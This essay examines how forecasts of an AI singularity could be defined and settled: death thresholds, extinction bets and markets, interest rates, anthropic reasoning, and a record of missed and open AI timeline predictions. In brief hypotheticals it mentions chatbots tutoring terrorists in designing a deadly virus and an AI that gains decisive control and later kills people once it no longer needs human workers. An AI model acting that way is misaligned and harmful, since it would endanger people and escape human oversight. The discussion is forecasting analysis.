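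The Second World War killed 2 to 4 percent of humanity, yet the world's population rose from about 2.3 billion in 1940 to 2.5 billion in 1950 because births outnumbered deaths. The war met the 1 percent test for deaths but would almost certainly have failed a test that required the population to fall by 1 percent.

With a 1 percent threshold, the criterion gives at least two false positives in roughly the past 110 years. The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 might be another, since estimates of its death toll range from about 15 million to more than 45 million, and 1 percent of the world's 3 billion people was 30 million.

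Lower thresholds are worse because natural pandemics can cross them. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, used a threshold of about a million deaths when estimating the chances of various disasters. It counted four natural pandemics of that size in the past hundred years: COVID-19, HIV/AIDS, the Hong Kong flu, and the 1957–58 influenza. At that rate, the chance of at least one more in the next ten years is 1 − (1 − 4/100)^10, or about 34 percent. The group's forecast was 22 percent.

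The chance of another false positive at the 1 percent threshold is harder to estimate. Duke-NUS reports that the yearly probability of a pandemic like that of 1918 ranged from 0.3 to 1.9 percent over the centuries studied. If the probability stayed constant until 2100, the chance of at least one such pandemic would be about 20 percent at the low end of that range and 76 percent at the high end. The tournament's forecasts were lower. Clancy reports a median probability of 3.6 percent among superforecasters and 8.1 percent among experts that a non-engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity by 2100. Astral Codex Ten finds those figures reasonable because medicine has improved since most of the plagues in the historical record. Even so, an 8 percent chance of a false positive is high for a test meant to detect the singularity.

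Raising the threshold to 10 percent removes nearly all of these cases. It would also exclude a disaster that killed 800 million people, about ten times the death toll of the Second World War.

### How long it takes to count

Death statistics were better for COVID-19 than for any earlier pandemic, but the count was still slow and disputed. By the end of 2021, governments had reported about 5.4 million deaths. In March 2022 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimated that there had been 18.2 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, with a range from 17.1 to 19.6 million. Two months later the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated 14.9 million for the same period, with a range from 13.3 to 16.6 million, which doesn't overlap with the institute's.

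Estimates of the pandemic's death toll vary partly because many countries don't register all deaths and, early in the pandemic, many patients died without a test. Excess deaths also depend on a forecast of how many people would have died without the pandemic, and researchers can reasonably make that forecast in different ways. The largest dispute was over India, where the government had recorded about 480,000 COVID-19 deaths and rejected the method the WHO used to estimate 4.7 million excess deaths.

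None of this changes the result at the 1 percent threshold, because even the highest of these figures is about a quarter of the 78 million deaths needed at the time. It would matter in a disaster with a death toll close to a threshold. The WHO's range extends about 11 percent either side of its estimate. With the same relative error, estimates of a true toll of 830 million could range from about 740 to 920 million. If governments missed as large a share of the deaths as they did in 2020 and 2021, their official count would be about 300 million, less than 4 percent of humanity.

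World population figures would be little help at first in measuring deaths from a catastrophe. The UN Population Division still lists the 2024 edition of its estimates as the current one, so its figure of 63.6 million deaths for 2026 is a projection. A catastrophe this year would not change that figure until the UN published a new edition.

These delays seem tolerable for a historian but not for anyone hoping for a warning. If a disaster killed half of humanity in a month, people would know without official statistics, but the information would come too late to be of much use.

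### Who or what killed them

A rule that counts only deaths from AI would remove the false positives from wars and natural plagues. But it would require deciding which deaths AI had caused, and that would be difficult in the most likely disasters.

Clancy discusses how language models could help terrorists make biological weapons. Terrorists have had trouble doing so mainly because the laboratory work takes specialist skill, and language models could lower that barrier by acting as tutors. Suppose a small group used a chatbot to design a virus that killed 900 million people. The tournament had separate questions for engineered pathogens and for AI, and the deaths seem to belong under both. Under the Ragnarök wording, a judge would have to decide whether the deaths were "principally" due to the deployment of AI. The group's intentions, the virus and the chatbot were all necessary, and the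 wording doesn't specify how to rank them.

Nuclear war raises the same question. Some tournament participants worried that armed forces would adopt AI for strategic planning without properly understanding it. If bad advice from such a system led a general to recommend a launch, the missiles would kill people the same way they would have without AI.

A judge could instead ask whether the victims would have lived if the AI had never existed. This rule is clear in principle, but it covers a very wide range of deaths. A war over AI chip factories might never have happened without AI, so its deaths could count even if no machine had outthought anyone.

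Both methods of counting deaths make it harder to attribute them to an AI. Excess deaths include victims whom doctors never diagnosed, but the total doesn't show what killed them. Counting deaths individually records the cause but misses many victims. For COVID-19, the excess-death estimate was almost three times the individual count, even though doctors had a test for the virus, and no test on a body would show that an AI was responsible.

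### A singularity in which nobody dies

False negatives are a bigger problem for the threshold. If superhuman AI arrived and treated people well, or left them alone, the death rate would not rise and the criterion would never be met. The industrial revolution, which Shalizi counts as the real singularity, coincided with rapid population growth.

Forecasts from the tournament suggest that this is the usual case. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters gave a 75 percent chance that, by 2100, the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. They gave only a 2.1 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by then. Even if every such catastrophe involved AGI, the death threshold would miss AGI's arrival about 97 times in 100. The tournament's AI experts gave 87 percent for AGI and 12 percent for an AI catastrophe,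 so on their figures the threshold would miss at least 86 cases in 100.

These numbers are uncertain because the forecasts date from 2022, only five AI experts answered the AGI question, and the superforecasters were inconsistent. In a survey after the tournament that defined AGI differently, the superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at just 13 percent. But the two probabilities would have to change a lot to imply that most arrivals of AGI come with mass death.

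A later project by the same institute separated the two questions even more sharply. Karger says it brought together 22 people, some very worried about AI and some sceptical. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95 percent of economically relevant domains, an event that most people would call the singularity. Yet the worried group put the risk from AI by that date at 25 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.1 percent, a 250-fold difference.

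Defining the singularity by a death threshold therefore confuses the event with one of its possible results. Nuclear weapons changed world politics in 1945 but have never killed 1 percent of humanity, so by that standard they would not yet have arrived.

A population-loss threshold dates the singularity to the deaths, which may come long after the point of no return. For example, an AI system could gain decisive control but cause mass death only fifteen years later, once it no longer needed human workers. Similarly, a disease that made everyone infertile would doom humanity at once but cause no extra deaths, and the population would not fall by 10 percent in any five-year period until the survivors had grown old.

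### What the threshold is good for

Supporters of a death threshold can reply that it measures what matters for safety, since people who fear AI are mainly afraid of dying, not of a growth curve bending or a machine writing better legal briefs. The threshold also lets people compare their fears. Karger notes that policy debates about extinction often assume the risk is large enough to matter without saying how large anyone thinks it is. Two people who can't agree whether Altman is right that the singularity has started can still each estimate the chance that a tenth of humanity will die by 2050.

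This is a good reason to use the threshold to measure risk, but not to define the singularity, because a nuclear war fought without computers would matter just as much for safety.

Even as a measure of risk, a population-loss threshold leaves out harms other than death. According to *Extinction of the human species*, existential risks include the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential as well as its extinction. Machines might take over every important decision while keeping eight billion people alive and well fed. Many people who worry about AI would consider that a disaster, but a death count would not detect it.

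The institute's later project tried to cover more of these cases. Its list of bad outcomes included one in which AI caused both a human population drop of at least 50 percent and a large drop in human wellbeing. Requiring both guards against some errors, but wellbeing is much harder to measure than deaths, so the test loses some of the precision that made a death threshold attractive.

The period covered also mattered a great deal. The groups were far apart about 2100 but close to agreement about the next 1,000 years, over which the worried group gave a 40 percent chance that something on the list would happen and the sceptics gave 30 percent. Greaves shows in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that, without a deadline, defining an existential catastrophe simply as human extinction would make one inevitable, because humanity is certain to go extinct at some time.

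### Longevity escape velocity

Death rates could also mark a singularity by falling. Kurzweil expects medicine, with the help of AI, to reach longevity escape velocity, a term the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey popularized. This is the point at which medical progress adds at least a year to a person's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil expects the most diligent people to reach it in about 2030, some 15 years before his date for the Singularity.

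A simple rule about ageing turns this into a number. An adult's yearly risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, which means it rises by about 9 percent with each birthday. If medicine cut the death rate at every age by a little over 8 percent a year, the two changes would cancel out, and a person's risk would stay the same for life. With a constant yearly risk h, remaining life expectancy is

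1/h

An American aged 60 has about a 1 percent chance of dying within a year. If that risk did not rise with age, that person could expect to live about another 100 years, compared with about 23 today.

Death rates in rich countries have fallen by perhaps 1 to 2 percent a year over the long run, so progress would have to become at least four times as fast to reach escape velocity. The speedup needed in life expectancy is similar. Life expectancy in whichever country had the highest at the time rose by about three months a year for most of the time since 1840, and escape velocity requires about twelve months a year.

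National statistics can test this criterion, which makes it better than most of Kurzweil's. But his prediction is about "diligent" people, and official life tables don't separate them from everyone else. A few thousand rich patients could reach escape velocity without visibly changing a country's figures. The criterion also doesn't require a superhuman machine, since ordinary researchers might meet it with better drugs. Even if a superhuman AI were built, it might not cure any diseases.

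The escape-velocity threshold, like the growth thresholds, also needs protection against rebounds. American life expectancy rose by 1.1 years in 2022, from 76.4 to 77.5, which is faster than escape velocity. It rose because fewer people were dying of COVID-19, and it was still more than a year below its 2019 level. A usable rule would count only gains above the previous peak and require them to continue for about a decade, to rule out a rebound.

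## Settling a forecast that might leave no survivors

If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to settle a bet on it or collect the winnings. Otherwise, a criterion such as "humanity goes extinct by the end of 2035" seems easy to judge, because nobody has to wait for revised figures, as with GDP, or argue over a death toll.

### What an extinction contract is worth

A contract could pay $1 if humanity goes extinct by the end of 2035. In an ordinary prediction market, a trader who thinks an event has a 20 percent chance will buy a $1 contract on it at any price below 20 cents. At 5 cents, she expects to make 15 cents per contract.

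That calculation fails when the event is extinction. She has a 20 percent chance of winning a dollar she won't be alive to spend, and an 80 percent chance of surviving and losing 5 cents. Since she cannot gain either way, the contract is worth nothing to her, even if she puts the chance of extinction at 90 percent.

The opposite contract pays $1 if humanity survives. At 95 cents, it makes a profit in every future where the buyer can spend money, so even a pessimist should want it. The only drawback is the wait. If savings earn 4 percent a year, a dollar at the end of 2035 is worth about 70 cents today, so nobody should pay more than that for the survival contract. The price of the extinction contract could therefore be anywhere up to 30 cents without giving anyone a financial reason to correct it.

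A trader could still make money by selling her extinction contract to a more frightened buyer before 2035. That buyer could then make money only by reselling it, because the contract itself can never pay him.

Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists several markets of this kind on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money called mana. A commenter warns that these markets "effectively serve as mana-weighted polls". In one of them, people bet on whether an AI that had wiped out humanity would resolve the relevant markets correctly.

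### Markets that cancel themselves

Some markets cancel all bets if everyone dies. In Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?*, traders gave 42 percent to an "AI winter", 30 percent to benign superintelligence, 15 percent to an international moratorium and 13 percent to other reasons. These figures add up to 100 percent because no bet pays out on extinction.

The prices are therefore probabilities conditional on survival, so people who disagree about the risk of extinction can accept the same figure. The 30 percent figure for benign superintelligence implies a 15 percent chance overall if the risk of extinction is 50 percent, and almost 30 percent if that risk is 1 percent. The market's creator ruled that "benign" covers a superintelligence that has killed many people, as long as the species survives.

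Bets on other subjects, including the 2026 *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, also pay out only if the bettors survive. Suppose the true chances were 20 percent for explosive growth, 60 percent for ordinary growth and 20 percent for extinction. The bettors could collect only in the first two cases, so fair odds would be based on a 25 percent chance of explosive growth.

Thresholds that leave survivors distort prices much less. Let p be the trader's probability of a disaster and d the share of people it kills. If she runs the average risk of dying, she breaks even at a price of

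p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

For a trader who puts the chance of the disaster at 20 percent, this gives:

| Share of humanity killed | Break-even price |
|---|---|
| 1% | 19.8 cents |
| 10% | 18.4 cents |
| 50% | 11.1 cents |
| 95% | 1.2 cents |
| 100% | 0 |

At the 10 percent threshold, the distortion is under 2 cents, which is small compared with the disagreements among forecasters. The formula assumes that the exchange still exists after the disaster and that a dollar buys as much as before. Both assumptions become less plausible as the death toll rises.

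Prediction markets on a series of rising death tolls might let readers extrapolate to the probability of extinction. This would work if the largest disasters were scaled-up versions of smaller ones. If everyone dies at once, as Yudkowsky expects, the smaller disasters never happen, and low prices in those markets would be falsely reassuring.

### Paying the pessimist first

The economist Bryan Caplan found a way to bet real money on the end of the world by having the optimist pay in advance. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the terms. In 2017 Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if "nonaligned AI" has not ended the world before 1 January 2030.

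The bet's detailed terms are meant to prevent disputes. The world has not ended if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". Caplan also wins if the AI that ends the world is controlled by a person who specifically wanted to end it. If everyone seems to be alive, the bettors will treat everyone as alive, even if they might be living in a simulation or deceived by an AI. Each man's heirs can inherit his side of the bet.

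Doubling $100 in 13 years takes a return of about 5.5 percent a year after inflation. Caplan regards the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below that level. He would have offered the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he couldn't collect if the world ended. In every future where he is alive to be paid, he does better than he would have done with bonds, so his willingness to bet is almost no evidence of how likely he thinks doom is.

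Yudkowsky's side is only slightly more informative. He breaks even at a 50 percent chance of doom if he values a dollar today the same as a dollar in 2030, and at 35 percent if he discounts the future by 2 percent a year. Caplan had never lost a public bet, and according to the terms, Yudkowsky was also trying to exploit this ability to keep the world from ending.

A bigger weakness is the risk that the pessimist won't repay. He benefits only if he spends the money before the world ends, so the optimist has to trust him to find twice as much later. Collateral would protect the optimist, but the pessimist couldn't spend money locked in an account. Large bets are therefore hard to arrange between strangers.

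In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports a second bet, with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date. That is a return of about 19 percent a year, so a pessimist who can borrow from a bank for less should do that instead. Caplan says he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively, and he takes this as a sign that they don't fully believe their forecasts. But someone who puts doom at 50 percent still has an even chance of surviving and having to repay the debt, so they could believe a very gloomy forecast and still be cautious about borrowing.

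Colbourn has also made a €10,000 bet. In the discussion under *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, one participant argues that a smaller amount "would not have the same impact". If bettors are partly paying for publicity, they may accept poor odds, which makes the odds a worse guide to what they believe.

Bettors can avoid these difficulties by choosing an event they would probably survive. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a bet that Karnofsky wins if the world economy changes dramatically, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. Either man can expect to be paid normally if he wins, although Caplan is the judge.

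### Scoring forecasters against one another

Forecasters can also be paid before the event if their reward depends on other forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose dividing skilled forecasters into two independent groups and asking each person to predict the other group's median answer, with larger prizes for closer predictions. Prizes for a question about the year 2100 can then be paid within weeks. If forecasters expect the other group to be careful and accurate, their best strategy is to forecast the event itself as accurately as they can.

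In a randomized experiment on questions that later had answers, forecasters who used the method were as accurate as those whose reward depended on the actual outcome, and both groups beat a control group with no reward for accuracy. Karger and colleagues then asked superforecasters how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Nobody can check those forecasts directly, because nobody can observe how many people would have died without the policies.

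The paper illustrates the main danger with three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. The lazy answer is zero, a quick search gives 100 million, and serious modelling gives 500 million. The forecasters win the prize if they all agree on any answer, so they can win with the lazy one. In the model, one forecaster whom the others know to be diligent is enough to prevent this, because they have to match her answer to win.

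That solution assumes that diligent people reach the same answer, but they disagree about extinction. In the 2022 tournament, a superforecaster rewarded for predicting the experts' median should have answered 6 percent, even if she agreed with her own group that the chance was 1 percent.

Private information causes a similar problem. If a forecaster knows something that the other group doesn't, her best strategy is to ignore it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5 percent. Large teams help when the fact is in an obscure article, but much less when it comes from a confidential test inside an AI company.

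*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) still recommends the method for extinction, because ordinary scoring gives feedback too slowly. The method may be more useful for finding good forecasters than for settling their forecasts. According to *The forecasting proficiency test*, it takes about 100 questions to distinguish skill from luck, but people's predictions of other forecasts could reveal skill sooner. It is unknown whether that skill extends to an event with no precedent.

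### Reading beliefs from interest rates

Bond prices might show what investors expect, even without a contract on extinction. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise if investors expect either sudden wealth or death. People who expect either have little reason to save, and when people save less, borrowers have to pay higher rates.

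The simplest version of the argument uses the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to shift consumption from one year to another. The remaining term, ρ, combines impatience with the yearly risk of extinction. If σ is 1 and ρ is 1 percent, growth of 2 percent a year gives an interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. An extinction risk of 2.5 percent a year, which adds up to about 20 percent over nine years, raises the rate by only 2.5 percentage points.

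Actual rates are far below 31 percent. In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues noted that the 30-year real rate in the US ended 2022 at 1.6 percent. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong. By 31 March 2026 the rate had risen to 2.75 percent, according to Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Halperin said this was the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms, and that markets did not seem to be predicting explosive growth with strong confidence.

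His qualification about confidence matters because the 31 percent figure assumes that the boom is certain. Suppose investors see a 20 percent chance that, before a 30-year bond matures, they will be dead or so rich that the payment hardly matters. The bond then loses at most 20 percent of its value, which adds less than 0.75 percentage points to its yearly yield over 30 years. Even a 50 percent chance adds only about 2.3 points. By Halperin's estimate, long-term rates have risen by 3 points or more since the depths of the pandemic, probably because of inflation and monetary policy. Today's rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't regard a boom or extinction as nearly certain, but weak evidence about whether they see a 20 percent chance.

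The link between growth and interest rates has reasonable support. Chow and colleagues found that when inflation-linked bonds in the US, Britain, Australia and Canada had higher yields, faster growth tended to follow over the next decade or more.

They found essentially no direct evidence on the effect of extinction risk, so they relied on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and invested more in education after a new AIDS therapy lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) offers a reason to think such studies understate the effect of extinction risk. A parent who expects to die young can still save for her children, but extinction would kill them too.

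Chow and colleagues point out that anyone who thinks the market is wrong can bet on rising rates. That bet works for a trader who expects an economic boom, but one who expects extinction profits only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to spend the money. Bond prices may never move if death comes without warning.

### Yields that fall on AI news

The newest evidence mostly points the opposite way from the theory. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around 17 releases that coincided with Metaculus forecasters moving their expected date for general AI earlier.

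In the simplest model that Andrews and Farboodi consider, the average release either lowered investors' expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or cut their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. The second explanation is hard to believe if the cuts accumulated. Thirty releases would have cut the estimate by about 3 points, so investors would have had to start with a yearly chance of at least 3 percent, almost twice the 30-year real interest rate at the end of 2022.

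The paper also tests for changes in the odds of extinction by comparing the price of an ordinary government bond with that of an inflation-protected bond of the same maturity. Both bonds would be worthless if humanity went extinct, so a higher chance of extinction should lower both prices by the same proportion and leave their ratio unchanged. The ratio did change at long maturities, so extinction odds cannot be the whole explanation.

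Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, studied the natural rate of interest, which is the real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had faded. Many estimates of it have risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020. But their four estimates each fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points over the three-day windows around AI releases, so this kind of AI news doesn't explain the rise. Government budget news explained about a fifth of it, and news from the Federal Reserve explained none.

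A Reuters column in May 2026 suggested instead that long-term yields may be rising because of AI companies' spending plans. Both could be right, because companies often announce investments on days when they release no model, and the three-day windows would miss the effect of those announcements.

Some models also imply that good news about AI should lower yields. An abstract by the economist Caleb Maresca, in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), describes one where growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the risk-free rate falls to almost zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that this can happen when the gains go to people who own risky assets, while the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to consume less.

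In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) focus on public debt instead. Faster growth raises tax revenue far more than it raises government spending, which makes the debt safer. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year could lower yields by about 0.7 points if investors fully took it into account. Until economists agree whether faster AI progress should raise or lower yields, a change in yields cannot settle a forecast about AI.

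### Does survival count as evidence?

Only survivors can examine the record, so they will always find that nothing has killed everyone, however dangerous the past was. Each year that humanity survives may therefore be weaker evidence against people who predicted extinction than it seems.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that historical records understate the frequency of disasters that can wipe out observers. Suppose that in each period a planet has a 50 percent chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and that half of all eruptions end life. Out of 100 planets, 50 have no eruption in the first period, 25 have one and survive, and 25 die. Only a third of the 75 surviving planets have had an eruption, so their inhabitants would put the rate at 1 in 3, when it is really 1 in 2.

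If every eruption killed everyone, anyone alive to check the record would find no past eruptions. Ćirković and colleagues write that for such events "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

Tegmark and Bostrom had made a similar argument in 2005. If intelligent life takes 4.6 billion years to appear, they reasoned, Earth's survival for that long does not rule out that a typical region of space is sterilized every thousand years. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* avoids this problem by using the ages of habitable planets to set an upper bound on the risk, because frequent catastrophes would leave most observers on planets that formed early.

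Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is evidence, since it is more likely when disasters are rare. For example, suppose a planet has survived three periods with one eruption, and half of all eruptions are fatal. Its inhabitants want to know whether the true eruption rate is 1 in 2 periods or 1 in 3.

| | If the rate is 1 in 2 | If the rate is 1 in 3 |
|---|---|---|
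| Chance of surviving three periods | 42% | 58% |
| Chance of exactly one eruption, given survival | 44% | 38% |
| Chance of both | 19% | 22% |

The complete record supports 1 in 3, as it appears to, because the first row favours this lower rate more strongly than the second row favours the higher one. If eruptions were harmless, the same record would favour 1 in 3 by the same factor. The anthropic shadow argument relies on the second row.

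The dispute is over whether people may use the first row, given that they could never have observed their own extinction. The usual comparison is to a fishing net with six-inch holes. A catch of only large fish is no evidence about small ones, because the net would have missed them anyway. Thomas answers that the size of the holes normally doesn't depend on which fish are in the pond, whereas the existence of people late in Earth's history depends on how often disasters happen.

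Thomas also imagines a Martian who watches Earth from safety. She could have seen it die, so she can clearly treat its survival as evidence. He argues that an Earthling with the same data should reach the same conclusion.

Other replies agree. *Against Anthropic Shadow* concludes that simply estimating the risk from past frequency is probably fine, though its author concedes that many smart people disagree. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* defends the same conclusion under the self-sampling assumption, the rule that one should reason as if randomly selected from all the observers who exist. A forum discussion, also called *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, compares this rule with its main rival, which favours theories that predict more observers. In its example, the yearly risk of extinction is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 10. Under both rules, someone alive in the third year, the last one considered,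 should favour the lower risk by about 3 to 1.

These replies are convincing, but a short record of survival can rule out only high levels of risk. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. A constant yearly extinction risk above about 1 in 67,000 would have given the species less than a 5 percent chance of lasting that long. By the same standard, surviving the 81 years since the first nuclear weapons rules out a yearly risk above 3.6 percent. Surviving the four years since the release of ChatGPT rules out only a yearly risk above 53 percent, and that limit assumes that today's AI systems are no more dangerous than those of 2022.

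## The record of predicted dates

Forecasts of human-level AI are easier to check than forecasts of extinction, because people will be alive to check them when the date arrives. Every date predicted for human-level AI that has passed so far was too early. Over the past two years, however, most forecasts of AI scores on particular tests have underestimated progress.

### Dates that have passed

The missed dates below come from AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, *Timeline of AI timelines* and The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026). Musk's come from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The last column shows where each prediction stood in December 2026.

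| Forecaster | Made | Due by | Event | Has it happened since? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing | 1950 | 2000 | Computers pass for human in conversation | Yes |
| Herbert Simon | 1965 | 1985 | Machines can do any work a man can do | No |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | 2000 | Someone builds an ultraintelligent machine | No |
| Marvin Minsky | 1970 | 1978 | A machine has the general intelligence of an average person | Arguably |
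| I. J. Good | 1970 | 2003 | Human-level AI | Arguably |
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | 2010 | Computers have humanlike abilities | Arguably |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 1996 | 2021 | A singularity | Disputed |
| Peter Voss | 2007 | 2017 | Human-level AI | Arguably |
| Elon Musk | 2024 | 2025 | AI is smarter than any human | Not at everything |

"Arguably" means the answer depends on the definition. Today's models are better than an average person at mathematics and programming, but they can't do an average person's physical work.

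Some forecasters correctly predicted an event but expected it too soon. In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions notes that this took until 1997, 29 years after their deadline.

Yudkowsky gave several dates when he was young. One was a range of 2005 to 2020. His real guess was 2008 to 2015, and he widened it until a singularity outside the range seemed unlikely. He also had a "target date" of 2005, which he thought he had a reasonable chance of meeting with $100 million a year in funding. He has since asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. That is a good reason not to attribute the dates to him now, but they still count as misses.

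A list of failed predictions can't show how often forecasters are wrong. AI Impacts collected 21 analyses that gave real reasons for their views on timing, and most of their dates are still in the future. Until the event happens, every predicted date that has passed is a failure, however skilled the forecaster was.

### Dates still open

| Forecaster | Made | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | 2005–2030 | Greater-than-human intelligence |
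| *AI 2027* | 2025 | 2027 | AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence |
| Shane Legg | 2009 | 2028 | Human-level AI |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | 2029 | Human-level AI |
| Dani Eder | 1993 | 2035 | A singularity |
| David Waltz | 1988 | About 2037 | Human-level AI |
| Richard Sutton | 2015 | 2040 | Human-level AI (50 percent chance) |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | 2045 | The Singularity |

Vinge's talk contains two deadlines, and the later one is four years away. In the abstract, he predicts that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", which would be 2023. In the main text, he mentions the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and gives fixed dates so that his own deadline can't keep moving. A strict reader could call the forecast a failure based on the abstract, but the deadline in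 the main text doesn't pass until the end of 2030.

Kurzweil's 2029 date is the easiest to settle, because he has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. He predicts that by then a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to convince human judges that it is a person. The 2045 date has no comparable test.

Eder's prediction of 2035 rests on two arguments. One extends the growth of computer hardware until it matches the brain, and the other extends the hyperbolic growth of the human population, the pattern that produced the Doomsday date published in 1960. Population growth stopped following that curve long ago, so only the hardware argument remains.

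In 2025, a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario. Two of them, Lifland and Kokotajlo, found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on the quantities they had forecast was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. They raised this estimate to about 75 percent in July. At the 65 percent pace, the events the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay them further.

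Legg's 2028 and Sutton's 2040 are central estimates, not deadlines. Legg's is the average of the dates he considered possible, and Sutton thought human-level AI was as likely to come after 2040 as before it.

### Claims too vague to score

In 1967 Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions lists this as having failed by 1997, based on a generation of 30 years. Judging the prediction also requires a definition of "substantially". On another occasion Minsky said that AI would take between 5 and 500 years, a prediction that probably can't be proved wrong within the lifetime of anyone now alive.

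Other forecasts are conditional. In 1978 Moravec expected cheap hardware equal to a human brain within ten years, and machines that could think as well as people if software kept pace. It did not, so he can say that his forecast of thinking machines was never tested.

Ranges can also be too wide to be very useful. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff estimated in 1985 that a general theory of intelligence was one to fifty years away, and that a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability would follow ten or fifteen years later. Together, these estimates put the machine's arrival between 1996 and 2050. Nick Bostrom concluded in 2014 that human-level AI had a "fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century. Almost any outcome is compatible with that conclusion, though it may fairly describe what he knew.

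### Turning 95 forecasts into dates

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) made the first large study of AI predictions in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They used a database of 257 predictions going back to 1950, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute had compiled from the literature. Only 95 of the predictions gave a date for human-level AI.

To compare the predictions, Armstrong reduced each to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down. If a forecaster named a year with a 50 percent chance, he used that year, and if several experts had answered together, he used the median expert's year. Some forecasters gave a date only for something weaker or stronger than human-level AI, and he used that date unchanged. He had to judge whether phrases such as "during this century" meant a range or a deadline.

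These rules make the predictions comparable, but they alter some of them. Vinge's range runs to 2030, but the rules reduce it to 2017, which passed nine years ago. They reduce Solomonoff's range to 2023.

The predicted dates varied widely, and experts commonly differed by fifty years. About a third of the predictions placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead: 21 of the 62 that the study classed as expert and 13 of the 33 it classed as non-expert. A forecast of this length makes a researcher's work seem relevant and is unlikely to be proved wrong during the researcher's career. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts predicted no better than amateurs, and that current forecasts probably had the same faults as the failed ones.

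The comparison between experts and amateurs in Armstrong and Sotala (2012) was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. The study had used a column recording whether the prediction relied on "expert authority", meaning expert intuition without further argument. Kurzweil, Good, Moravec and two others appeared on both sides of the comparison because they gave reasons for some predictions but not others.

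Armstrong then compared four groups of forecasters, using a slightly edited version of the data:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups did differ, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The table doesn't show that any group had real expertise. People who think general AI is close are more likely to work on it, which would make those working on it optimistic whether or not they knew more.

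Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but defended the broader conclusion that experts are poor at predicting when AI will arrive. He pointed out that they still disagreed, that many of their predicted dates had already proved wrong, and that people rarely get good at a task without feedback. The disagreement is the strongest argument, because forecasts fifty years apart can't all be close to the truth.

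### Just in time to be saved

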